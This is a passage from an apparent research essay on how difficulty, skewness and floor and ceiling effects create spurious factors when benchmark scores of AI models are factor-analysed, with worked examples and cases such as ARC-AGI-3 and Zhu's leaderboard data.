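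Carroll's procedure assumes the test measures one ability, so the curve alone can't refute Guilford. But the curve does suggest why pitch tests might produce conspicuous difficulty factors. Carroll expected it to be steep for abilities such as pitch discrimination and shallow for knowledge such as vocabulary. A steep curve means the items depend closely on the ability, and in the previous section's calculations, such items produced the largest spurious factors.

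### Straight lines as the cause

In 1959 and 1960, W. A. Gibson traced difficulty factors to the curved relation between tests and factors, and McDonald then developed the general theory. Hattie summarises a simulation study by McDonald and Ahlawat from 1974, which he finds convincing. It had four results:

- If the probability of passing each item rises in a straight line with ability, there are no spurious factors.
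- A factor whose loadings correlate with difficulty may still be real.
- Items with quadratic curves can produce extra factors, but these need not have any connection with difficulty.
- Items with the S-shaped normal curve produce, in principle, a whole series of extra factors.

A small calculation confirms the result about straight lines. Suppose ability $x$ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the probability of passing is $0.9 + 0.1x$ for easy items, $0.5 + 0.5x$ for medium items and $0.1 + 0.1x$ for hard items. Phi is then 0.33 between two medium items, 0.11 between a medium item and an easy or hard one, and 0.04 for any pair without a medium item. A single factor reproduces all of these values, with loadings of 0.58 for the medium items and 0.19 for the rest. One factor is enough even though the pass rates range from 0.1 to 0.9, so unequal difficulty and phi don't produce an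 extra factor by themselves.

Equal difficulty doesn't guarantee a single factor either. Suppose half the test-takers pass each item and the items have S-shaped normal curves, but some depend strongly on ability (a loading of 0.9 for the hidden performance) and others weakly (a loading of 0.3). Phi is 0.60 between two strong items and 0.06 between two weak ones. With a single factor, phi between a strong item and a weak one would be 0.19, but it is actually 0.17. The gap is small, but differences in difficulty can't explain it. So Wherry and Gaylord's claim about items of equal difficulty is exact only if the items also depend equally strongly on the ability.

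McDonald and Ahlawat concluded that psychometricians should speak of "factors due to nonlinearity" instead of "factors due to difficulty". This view also gives a different answer to the problem Ferguson had raised. Wherry and Gaylord had answered it by keeping rank one as the mark of a homogeneous test and changing the correlation coefficient. Hattie points out that a single ability with cubic curves gives a correlation matrix of rank three, so rank one can't be a necessary condition. He counts a test as unidimensional if one latent trait accounts for all the dependence between items. Among people with the same amount of that trait, those who pass one item are then no more or less likely to pass another.

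If McDonald's explanation is right, tetrachoric correlations should work when the curve is the S-shaped normal curve from the previous section, because they rest on the same assumptions and correct for that particular curvature. Guessing changes the curve, because the weakest test-takers then pass half the time, so the correction fails. According to Hattie, Lord and Melvin Novick had made a related objection in 1968, that we can expect tetrachorics to have a single common factor only under certain normality assumptions.

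### Why the problem remains in practice

The extra factors appear whatever they are called. In the straight-line example, the weakest test-takers passed an easy item 80% of the time and the strongest passed it every time. The line couldn't be any steeper without exceeding a probability of 1. An item with an extreme pass rate can therefore follow a straight line only if it barely separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Easy and hard items that separate them well nearly always have curves, and these usually bend in opposite directions. So in most tests, difficulty is a good warning sign of curvature, even if it is not the cause. According to Hattie, a major consequence of using linear factor analysis on right-or-wrong items is that very easy and very hard items seem to measure something different from the rest.

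McDonald's alternative, nonlinear factor analysis, had little effect on practice. Apart from work by McDonald and his collaborators, Hattie found only one application, by Lam in 1980. Lam reported that a one-factor model with linear and squared terms fitted data from Raven's Progressive Matrices much better than linear models with one or two factors. This result supports McDonald's interpretation of his own Raven data.

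Researchers who keep using linear factor analysis need a way to recognise spurious factors. Green (1983), in *Identifiability of Spurious Factors Using Linear Factor Analysis with Binary Items*, addressed this problem for right-or-wrong items. The simplest check compares the items' average scores. O'Connor, in *Cautions Regarding Item-Level Factor Analyses*, quotes Ira Bernstein's 1988 advice to always compute the mean and standard deviation of the items that define each factor. Bernstein saw strong reason to suspect a statistical cause if one factor consisted mostly of items with high averages and another of items with low averages. McDonald and Ahlawat's results limit this check, because real factors can also correlate with item difficulty and spurious factors do not always do so.

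O'Connor also warns that difficulty factors can pass a version of parallel analysis that many researchers would expect to exclude them. In this version, the analyst shuffles the real answers within each item, so the random tables have exactly the same pass rates as the data. But shuffling also destroys every relation between items, so this version still rules out only factors that could arise by chance.

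### Items and whole tests

Giving partial credit does not reliably fix the problem. O'Connor writes that items with four to ten ordered response options are often as bad as right-or-wrong items, or worse, citing Bernstein and Gary Teng's 1989 paper *Factoring Items and Factoring Scales Are Different*. The paper's subtitle attributes the spurious evidence for several dimensions to "item categorization", the division of answers into a few categories. According to O'Connor, a common recommendation is to add the items up into small scales and factor those instead.

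Summing items gives scores with many more possible values but doesn't remove the effect of difficulty. *The Factorial Analysis of Multiple Item Tests* derives the covariance between tests with many items and finds that unequal difficulty tends to introduce a spurious factor there too. Van der Ven and Ellis met the same problem in 2000 when they grouped the items of Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices into subsets that each measured one thing, and factored the subset scores. They found two factors where they might have expected one, and judged that the second could be an artefact of skewed scores.

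This matters for AI because analysts usually factor benchmark averages, which are scores on whole tests. McDonald recalled that the early debate was about which coefficient to use for items, while the Pearson correlation between continuous scores had seemed "God-given". Wherry and Gaylord's remedy is of little use for benchmark averages, since a tetrachoric correlation can be computed only from right-or-wrong results. An analyst could turn each average into a pass or a fail, but would lose most of the information in it. Wherry and Gaylord's explanation applies best to single items that test-takers can't guess. By 2005, psychometricians could combine their explanation with McDonald's. Bauer (2005) cites both as evidence that difficulty factors may emerge in a linear model. He prefers nonlinear item response models or polychoric correlations, which extend tetrachorics to more than two ordered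 categories.

McDonald's explanation is the most useful of the three for AI benchmarks because it applies to both items and averages, which all have a minimum and a maximum. It does not rule out Guilford's hypothesis that harder tasks may draw on a different ability, but that hypothesis is more plausible when the tasks differ in kind. The tasks in the pitch test differed only in the size of a frequency gap, and Guilford could not say what his three abilities were.

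## What do floors and ceilings do to factors computed from benchmark scores?

A benchmark score averages the results of many right-or-wrong items, so it can take far more values than a single item. But if nearly all the items are hard, or nearly all are easy, the score still rises with ability along a curve rather than a straight line. A linear factor analysis can turn such curves into an extra factor, as it does with single items.

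### From item curves to benchmark scores

A model's expected score on a benchmark is the average of its chances of passing each question. Kearns works out the case in which all the questions are equally hard. The model then has the same chance of passing each one, so the number it passes follows a binomial distribution, and its expected share of correct answers equals that chance. The benchmark's curve therefore has exactly the same shape as the curve for a single question, however many questions there are.

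Averaging removes noise, which can make a difficulty factor easier to see. With the noisiest items in the earlier calculations, phi was 0.10 between two hard items and 0.07 between a hard item and an easy one, a gap an analyst could easily overlook. If each benchmark averages a very large number of these items, two hard benchmarks correlate at 1, while a hard benchmark and an easy one correlate at only 0.66.

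Mixing items of different difficulty straightens the curve, because models at each level of ability are just beginning to pass some of the items. Suppose five models have abilities of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and a benchmark's items are spread evenly in difficulty from −6 to 6 on the same scale. The models score about 18%, 33%, 50%, 67% and 82%, so their scores rise almost linearly with ability. If every item had a difficulty of 0, they would score about 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%.

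Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, build this into a model of benchmark scores. They assume that scores rise roughly in a straight line with capability unless the benchmark is too easy or too hard, and they approximate this with an S-shaped logistic curve:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}} .$$

$C$ is the AI model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ is the slope, which is gentler when the benchmark's tasks vary more in difficulty. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions accounted for 71% of the variance on average. The researchers don't claim that one number fully describes a model. Claude models, for example, scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. The researchers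 take this as weak evidence that developers specialise. A single ability, related to scores by a curve, therefore describes much of the data, but there may be other abilities too.

### Five models on three benchmarks

An invented example shows how these curves affect a factor analysis. The same five models take an easy, a medium and a hard benchmark. All three benchmarks follow the formula with a slope of 1, and their difficulties are −3, 0 and 3.

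| Model's ability | Easy benchmark | Middle benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 26.9% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| −2 | 73.1% | 11.9% | 0.7% |
| 0 | 95.3% | 50.0% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 88.1% | 26.9% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 98.2% | 73.1% |

All three benchmarks rank the models in the same order, and there is no noise. Even so, the easy and hard benchmarks correlate at only 0.56, and each correlates at 0.84 with the middle one. The two weakest models are 46 points apart on the easy benchmark and less than one point apart on the hard one. These gaps are reversed for the two strongest models.

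A one-factor model can't reproduce these correlations. The middle benchmark would need a loading of 1.12, but a loading in a one-factor model is the benchmark's correlation with the factor, so it can't exceed 1. In a principal component analysis, the first component explains 83% of the variance and the second explains 15%. The second contrasts the easy benchmark with the hard one. If we measure both scores in standard deviations from the average and subtract the hard score from the easy one, the five models get −1.11, 0.53, 1.18, 0.53 and −1.11, which is the arch pattern again.

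The second eigenvalue is 0.44, so Kaiser's rule would discard the component. But if the battery had three benchmarks at each level of difficulty, the eigenvalue would be 1.33 and the rule would keep the component. On the logit scale, which replaces each score $s$ with $\ln(s/(1-s))$, scores on every benchmark are linear in ability and all the correlations are 1.

The size of the effect depends on how much the models differ in ability. If their abilities ranged only from −1 to 1, the easy and hard benchmarks would correlate at 0.88, and the second component would explain 4% of the variance. A moderate spread of item difficulties within each benchmark reduces the effect less. If the hard benchmark's items ranged in difficulty from 1 to 5 and the easy benchmark's from −5 to −1, the correlation for the original five models would rise only from 0.56 to 0.66.

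### Skewed scores and sampling error

The strongest model accounts for 70% of the variance on the hard benchmark because the other four score much lower. Statisticians call such a lopsided distribution skewed. When the same few models account for most of the variance in two skewed sets of scores, they can also determine the correlation between the two benchmarks. Suppose 97 models score between 0% and 2% on each of two hard benchmarks, with no relation between the two sets of scores, and three other models score 40% on both. The correlation across all 100 models is 0.99, and without those three it is zero. Three models are too few to tell whether they share an ability that the rest lack or come from a developer that trained them for both benchmarks.

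Skewness can also separate tests into groups. *Bind Recovery of Sparse Factor Structures by Signal Cancellation* (2024) describes a "ghost factor" that appears because variables skewed in the same direction correlate more strongly than variables skewed in opposite directions, even if all of them depend on one factor. Schepers (2004), in *The power of multiple battery factor analysis*, found a similar effect in whole ability tests, which are more like benchmark averages than single items are. He analysed two batteries of aptitude tests taken by 1,598 first-year university students. Ordinary factor analysis gave three factors, which he interpreted as factors of skewness. Multiple battery factor analysis, which looks for factors shared between batteries, also gave three, but these reflected the tests' content.

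Extreme values can also make the rules for counting factors give the wrong number. In an example from *The Spurious Factor Dilemma* (2025), the data have one real factor, with an eigenvalue near 7, but extreme values in the noise produce another eigenvalue near 5.5, so standard methods would probably count two factors. Percentages are bounded, but rescaling can turn a high score into an extreme value. In the example with 100 models, a score of 40% is 5.7 standard deviations above the average.

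Rescaling causes a different problem when a column has almost no spread, because every column ends up with the same variance whether the models differ by fifty points or by one. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, list the top five scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, as 99.2%, 99.0%, 98.3%, 98.2% and 98.2%. Five problems separate the first model from the last. The standard deviation of these scores is 0.48 points, while the usual formula for the sampling error of a score $s$ on $n$ items,

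$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}},$$

gives 0.53 points. Chance alone could therefore account for the whole spread, although the formula somewhat overstates the error in comparisons between models that answered the same questions. In a table of only these five models, rescaling would give those few problems as much weight as large differences on another benchmark.

Sampling error is smaller near the limits than in the middle of the scale, where it would be 2.2 points for a test of this length. But the differences between models shrink even faster, so chance error makes up a larger share of the variation in scores. This error is usually unrelated to results on other benchmarks, so it lowers the benchmark's correlations with them. *A note on structured means analysis for a single group* (2015) likewise explains that floor effects typically reduce both variances and correlations, and that a ceiling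 may reduce loadings.

Unrelated noise can make a saturated benchmark look like a separate ability, though it doesn't create a shared factor. In a principal component analysis, a benchmark whose scores are uncorrelated with all the others gets its own component with an eigenvalue of exactly one, which is Kaiser's threshold for keeping a component. Parallel analysis would usually reject that component.

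### Hard limits, guessing and wrong answer keys

A logistic curve never reaches 0% or 100%, so two models of unequal ability always have expected scores that differ at least slightly, but their actual scores can be identical. If the hard benchmark in the example had 100 items, the weakest model would score exactly zero 91% of the time and the next weakest 51% of the time, although their abilities are two units apart.

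Floors and ceilings can produce a second factor even without noise. In *Why Factor Analyses with Negatively Keyed Items Fail*, Barchard and Russell (2020) say that questionnaire items worded in opposite directions often form separate factors, partly because each item may cover only half of the dimension. They show that two opposite measures of this kind correlate at −0.467 instead of −1.

The same calculation applies to benchmarks. Suppose models differ in one normally distributed ability. An easy benchmark gives every model above the average the maximum score, and a hard one gives every model below the average zero. If scores otherwise rise linearly with ability, the two benchmarks correlate at 0.467. A battery with three of each has a second eigenvalue of 1.6, so Kaiser's rule would give two abilities.

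Guessing distorts tetrachoric correlations between single items, but it doesn't change Pearson correlations between expected scores if every item has the same chance rate. If that rate is $c$ and a model's expected score without guessing is $s$, its expected score with guessing is $c + (1-c)s$, which is a linear function of $s$.

Guessing makes weak models harder to tell apart because it increases sampling error relative to the differences between their scores, and this lowers a benchmark's observed correlations. On a hard benchmark with 200 items and no guessing, the models with abilities of −4 and 0 would differ by 4.7 points, with sampling errors of about 0.2 and 1.5 points. With four answer options, they would differ by only 3.5 points, and each would have a sampling error of about 3 points.

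Wrong answer keys lower the ceiling. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, so a benchmark can be saturated while still seeming to have room for improvement. As with guessing, a uniform error rate doesn't change the correlations between expected scores. But the strongest models may differ mainly in their scores on the faulty items, and a model that has seen the wrong answers in training can score above the effective ceiling.

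Something like this may have happened with coding benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that the tests for many frequently failed SWE-bench Verified tasks reject correct solutions. OpenAI also reported that scores increasingly reflect whether models saw the relevant repositories in training. If several benchmarks drew on the same repositories, exposure to them could produce a factor that is neither a difficulty factor nor an ability.

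### When a ceiling removes a dimension

Floors and ceilings can also make two abilities look like one. Suppose 97 recent models differ in two unrelated abilities, mathematics and coding, but all score between 98% and 100% on a benchmark for each. Three old models score 60% on both benchmarks. Because the old models score so much lower on both, the correlation is again 0.99, and a factor analysis finds a single ability. If the analyst leaves out the old models, the correlation falls to zero, but the remaining differences in scores are so small that sampling error may hide both abilities.

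Factor analysis therefore tends to find too many factors when benchmarks are near opposite limits, and it can find too few when they are near the same limit. Whether a benchmark is near a limit, and which one, depends on the models in the table. Suppose developers replace each of the five models with one that is three units more able. The new models' scores on the hard benchmark exactly match the table's middle column, and their scores on the middle benchmark exactly match its easy column. On the easy benchmark, they score from 88% to over 99.9%. If researchers then build a benchmark with a difficulty of 6, the new models' scores on it match the original hard column.

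A factor analysis of the three hardest benchmarks would give the same correlations as before, but the benchmark previously at the hard end of the contrast would now be in the middle. By Guilford's reasoning, that benchmark might now measure a different ability, but in this example it always measures the same one.

Top scores on real benchmarks have risen a lot across model generations. Akhtar and colleagues list a best score of 6.9%, by GPT-2, from the 2021 paper behind MATH-500, and 99.2% for OpenAI's o3. On GPQA Diamond, the best score rose from 38.8% for GPT-4 in the 2023 paper to 87.7% for Grok 4. Pooling several generations of models in one table gives more variance on each benchmark, but it also widens the range of ability, and the curves relating scores to ability bend more over that wider range.

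New benchmarks have the opposite problem, a floor effect. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, because few models have done well on them and most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. Until more models score above the floor, the scores provide little information about the rest of the curve.

### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text-based benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated if its leading models can't be told apart statistically and their scores are approaching the highest level that seems attainable. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated.

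Their measure compares the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}.$$

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores, and $S$ is the saturation index, which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high or very high saturation. Of these 29, 14 reached 0.9. MATH-500 had an index of 0.92 and Humanity's Last Exam had 0.22.

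The index uses the best observed score in place of the ceiling, so it doesn't measure whether scores are near 100%. LiveBench had an index of 0.99 although its leading models scored about 79%, which the researchers describe as stagnation. The 29 benchmarks therefore don't separate the leading models well, but some of them may be far from any ceiling.

The share of benchmarks that counts as saturated also depends on how the researchers calculate the error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they use the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, which treats MATH-500 as if it had about 22 problems. With all 500, its index would fall from 0.92 to 0.14, although the gap between the first and fifth models would still not be statistically significant. When the researchers used the full number of items for every benchmark, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the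 same band out of five. The order of the benchmarks changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so the ranking is more reliable than the share that counts as saturated.

Age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that included other benchmark properties. The age trend was modest, and it was not statistically significant in a simple comparison. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, partly because the index depends on the standard error, which shrinks as the number of items grows.

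Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference to saturation, though the comparison is weak because the sample has at most eight private benchmarks. Benchmarks with open-ended questions were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age.

The index covers only the top five models, whereas a factor analysis usually includes weaker ones too. MATH-500 can't separate the leading models, so its column would be mostly noise in a table of those models alone. But it would easily separate them from GPT-2, so if the table went back that far, the column could have a large variance and serve as the easy end of a difficulty factor.

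## Why can a capability that rises from the floor look like a new factor?

A benchmark on which every model scores zero has no variance, so the analyst has to leave it out of the factor analysis. Once a few models score above zero, the benchmark enters the correlation matrix, and those few models determine all its correlations. Several benchmarks that rise from the floor together can then form their own factor, even if they require only the ability that the older benchmarks already measure.

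### Eight models and two new probes

Suppose eight models have abilities of 1 to 8 on a single scale, and scores on the older benchmarks rise linearly with ability. Two new probes are so hard that only the two strongest models score above zero on them.

| Model's ability | Older benchmarks | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 10% to 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | 70% | 10% | 8% |
| 8 | 80% | 40% | 45% |

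The older benchmarks correlate perfectly with one another. The two probes correlate at 0.997 with each other, but at only 0.68 and 0.66 with the older benchmarks. A single factor with those loadings would give a correlation of only 0.45 between the probes, so the analyst needs a second factor to account for the rest of their correlation, even though the example contains no second ability.

Whether the usual rules keep this factor depends on the number of probes and the number of models. With four older benchmarks and these two probes, the second eigenvalue is 0.85, so Kaiser's rule discards the factor because the eigenvalue is below 1. If researchers add two more probes, one matching A's scores and one matching B's, the eigenvalue rises to 1.32 and the rule keeps the factor. Parallel analysis would reject the factor in a table of eight models, but with a hundred models at each level of ability,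 the threshold falls to about 1.1 and the factor passes.

The effect is even stronger when only one model has left the floor. Any two probes on which that model alone scores above zero correlate at exactly 1, even if one consists of chess puzzles and the other of chemistry questions. If the table has $n$ models with evenly spaced abilities, and the strongest is the one above zero, each probe's correlation with the older benchmarks is

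$$\sqrt{\frac{3}{n+1}} .$$

This correlation between a probe and the older benchmarks is 0.58 with eight models and 0.18 with 96, the number in Zhu's table. Adding weak models therefore makes the probes look less like the older benchmarks. But the two probes look like one new factor only if the same models score above the floor on both. If only model 7 of the eight scored on one probe and only model 8 on the other, the probes would correlate at −0.14.

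The spurious factor shrinks as more models score above the floor. Suppose both probes stay at the floor up to an ability of 6 and gain ten points for each unit above that, while scores on the older benchmarks rise linearly throughout. The correlation between the probes and the older benchmarks is 0.61 for models with abilities from 1 to 7, 0.91 for abilities from 1 to 12, and 0.96 for abilities from 1 to 16. With real benchmarks the correlation may rise less, because the older benchmarks are often close to their ceiling by the time many models score above the floor on the newer ones.

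### ARC-AGI-3

AI scores on one recent benchmark rose from the floor within six months. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, introduces 135 small games on a grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two completed. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6.

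Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* recounts that Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that passes the game to the model and carries its replies back. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that only the 62.7%, from the standard harness, is comparable with Sol's 7.8%.

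The scoring rule keeps weak models' scores close to zero. For each level a model completes, the foundation divides the number of actions in the human baseline by the number the model took, then squares the result. Later levels also count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth a fifteenth of the score. A model that completed only the first level of every such game, using twice as many actions as the baseline, would score 1.7% overall.

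Scores this low contain little information about which model is better. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led at launch with 0.37%, followed by GPT 5.4 with 0.26%, Opus 4.6 with 0.25% and Grok-4.20 with zero. In the April version of the paper, Opus 4.6 is first instead of third. The two sets of scores correlate at only 0.71, although they cover the same four models on the same benchmark.

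Similar scores near the floor can also come from different weaknesses. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning records from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory of the game and act on it. GPT-5.5 more often came up with the right idea but failed to turn it into a plan. If finding the right idea and planning from it are separate abilities, a factor analysis could not have found them while both models scored almost nothing.

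By the autumn, some but not all models were scoring above the floor. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores on all three ARC benchmarks for nine models dated between 7 October and 17 November 2026. The two older benchmarks are sets of grid puzzles in which the model infers a rule from a few examples.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
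| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |
| Mercury 3 Preview | 88.5% | 61.8% | 0.17% |

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 correlate at 0.99 across these models, while ARC-AGI-3 correlates with them at 0.83 and 0.88. No model scores between 6% and 97% on ARC-AGI-3, so its correlations depend almost entirely on the difference between the top four models and the other five. Inkling 2 Small trails Gemini 4 Argon by 2 points on ARC-AGI-1, about 10 on ARC-AGI-2 and 95 on ARC-AGI-3.

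A single ability could produce these gaps if ARC-AGI-1 is near its ceiling and scores on ARC-AGI-3 climb steeply within a narrow range of ability. The top four models could also have an ability to explore unfamiliar games that the other five lack. The harness may also account for some of the difference, since Astra's two scores are 37 points apart. One benchmark can't form a shared factor by itself, but a second probe that the same four models passed and the other five failed would correlate almost perfectly with ARC-AGI-3.

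### Sudden scores, sudden abilities and new dimensions

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" of language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that these abilities are absent in smaller models and appear abruptly beyond a certain size or amount of computation. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the sudden rises in scores came from the choice of metric. When they replaced right-or-wrong scoring with continuous measures, most of the curves became smooth.

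All-or-nothing scoring can produce such a jump because the success rates of the individual steps multiply. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model must get every step right, and errors are independent. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time completes the task 0.1% of the time. At 70% per step it completes the task 2.8% of the time, at 90% it does so 35% of the time, and at 95% it does so 60% of the time. As reliability on each step improves steadily, the score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. The same models will therefore rise above the floor on any two ten-step tasks that depend on this reliability.

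Recent work suggests that the choice of metric doesn't explain every jump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures, including measures of the models' vocabulary and word length. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses a study by Du and colleagues in which abilities appear once a model's pre-training loss (its average error in predicting text) falls below a threshold, even when continuous metrics are used. The same paper discusses work by Lu and colleagues, who attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, linguistic knowledge and learning from examples in the prompt.

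The emergence dispute doesn't settle how many dimensions there are, because it is about how performance changes as models grow, while factor analysis is about how models differ from one another. If the strongest of the eight models had an ability of 14 instead of 8, it would be far ahead of the rest, but on benchmarks where scores rise in a straight line with ability, every correlation would still be 1 and one factor would be enough. Conversely, a second ability could grow slowly, without ever producing a jump, and still be a new dimension if models with the same general ability differed in it and these differences affected their scores.

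Even if the tipping point that Du and colleagues report is real, it is compatible with a single dimension. If an ability appears once a model's loss falls below a certain value, the loss alone predicts which models have it. A linear factor analysis could still produce a second factor from this threshold, as it did with the two probes.

Researchers can easily mistake a gap in difficulty for a new dimension. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that language models score above 90% on many categories of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but below 20% on ARC-AGI-2, and concludes that knowledge and fluid reasoning are "orthogonal challenges". In factor analysis, orthogonal means uncorrelated, and average scores can't show whether two tests are correlated. If three models scored 91%, 93% and 95% on the first test and 5%, 10% and 15% on the second, the averages would be far apart but the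 correlation would be exactly 1. Opus 5 has since scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, so the gap in averages was at least partly temporary.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) makes a better argument, based on what the tasks demand. It says that success on ARC-AGI-3 requires new AI capabilities, including exploration, planning, memory and goal acquisition. The older puzzles don't ask a model to discover a goal by acting, so a separate ability is plausible here, though it wasn't for Guilford's pitch test. But the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% would look much the same if these skills all improved along with general ability. ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change", which describes the size of the improvement but not how many abilities improved.

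### Other causes of zero scores

A model may also score zero because of how the test is run or because it does something other than fail at the task. Some of these causes only make a probe harder, while others are real differences between models that the first factor doesn't include.

| Cause | Why the score is zero | When it is a second dimension |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing scoring | One wrong step fails the whole task | Not by itself, since it only bends the curve |
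| Answer format | The grader can't read a correct answer | When equally able models differ in how well they follow the format |
| Tool access | The task needs code or search that the model lacks | When models with the same tools differ in their skill at using them |
| Context length | The model loses earlier parts of a long task | When models' limits differ and don't simply follow ability |
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | When equally able models differ in what they refuse |

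Lost context was a large part of the problem on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and cut off the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize found a similar effect in its own tests of Astra. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do, and at least 96.7% at every setting with the harness that preserved its reasoning. In a table like Zhu's, with a row for each reasoning setting, a single model could therefore account for much of the variance on ARC-AGI-3.

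Tools and handcrafted strategies can change scores even more. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a specially built harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. ARC Prize takes the first result as evidence that neither the answer format nor the way the model sees the grid was limiting the model. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports 99% on the public games with a harness that has models write each game's rules as a program and test it. The team used Opus 4.8, then reran the games it did worse on with a second model, Fable 5. ARC Prize has not verified the result.

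A better harness mostly makes the probe easier if every model in the table uses it. But if some rows come from one harness and some from another, probes run under both can produce a factor that separates the rows by harness.

Practice on a particular kind of task can create a real but narrow factor. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, so the company may have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. These results are consistent with targeted training, but they don't show what data Anthropic used. If developers differ in how much they train for such puzzles, a factor for puzzle games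 could appear, and it would be wrong to call it general exploration.

Refusal can produce nearly the same correlations as a floor. Suppose the eight models take two probes on dangerous chemistry and score ten points for each unit of ability, except that models 3 and 6 refuse every question and score zero. The two probes correlate at 1 with each other and at 0.70 with the older benchmarks, almost the same as in the first example. The second dimension is real this time, but it reflects differences in what the models will answer, not in what they know. The individual scores distinguish the two cases. In the first example, the six weakest models have all the zeros, while here the zeros belong to models 3 and 6, which both score below weaker models.

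## Do published factor analyses of AI systems show the artefact?

Published factor analyses of AI models rarely include every model's scores, which would be the best way to tell a floor or ceiling effect from a second ability. They do report loadings, eigenvalues and sometimes the shapes of the score distributions, which allow a partial check. Few of the researchers looked for difficulty factors themselves, so the suggestions below that difficulty explains a factor are inferences from the published results unless they are credited to a named researcher.

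### The third factor in Zhu's leaderboard data

The most detailed case is Zhu's table of twelve benchmarks, particularly the exploratory third factor, which Zhu interpreted as "physics and hard-reasoning". The factor's largest loadings are on CritPt (0.99), Humanity's Last Exam (0.49) and τ³-Banking (0.38), in which an AI agent carries out banking tasks under a set of policies.

These are also the three most skewed benchmarks in the battery, in the same order. Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive when most scores bunch at the low end. It is 3.8 for CritPt, 1.5 for Humanity's Last Exam and 0.9 for τ³-Banking. If the loadings were unrelated to skewness, the top three would match in order about once in 1,320 cases. That figure overstates the evidence, because nobody predicted the match before seeing the loadings. Zhu reports both the loadings and the skewness values but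 does not connect them.

Subject matter explains the factor less well. Banking has little in common with frontier physics, and GPQA Diamond and SciCode, a test of scientific programming, hardly load on the factor (0.04 and 0.20) even though both test science. "Hard reasoning" fits better, but it is difficult to separate from difficulty itself. The factor's three benchmarks may require long chains of reasoning that the others don't, or they may just be the ones on which most models score near the floor.

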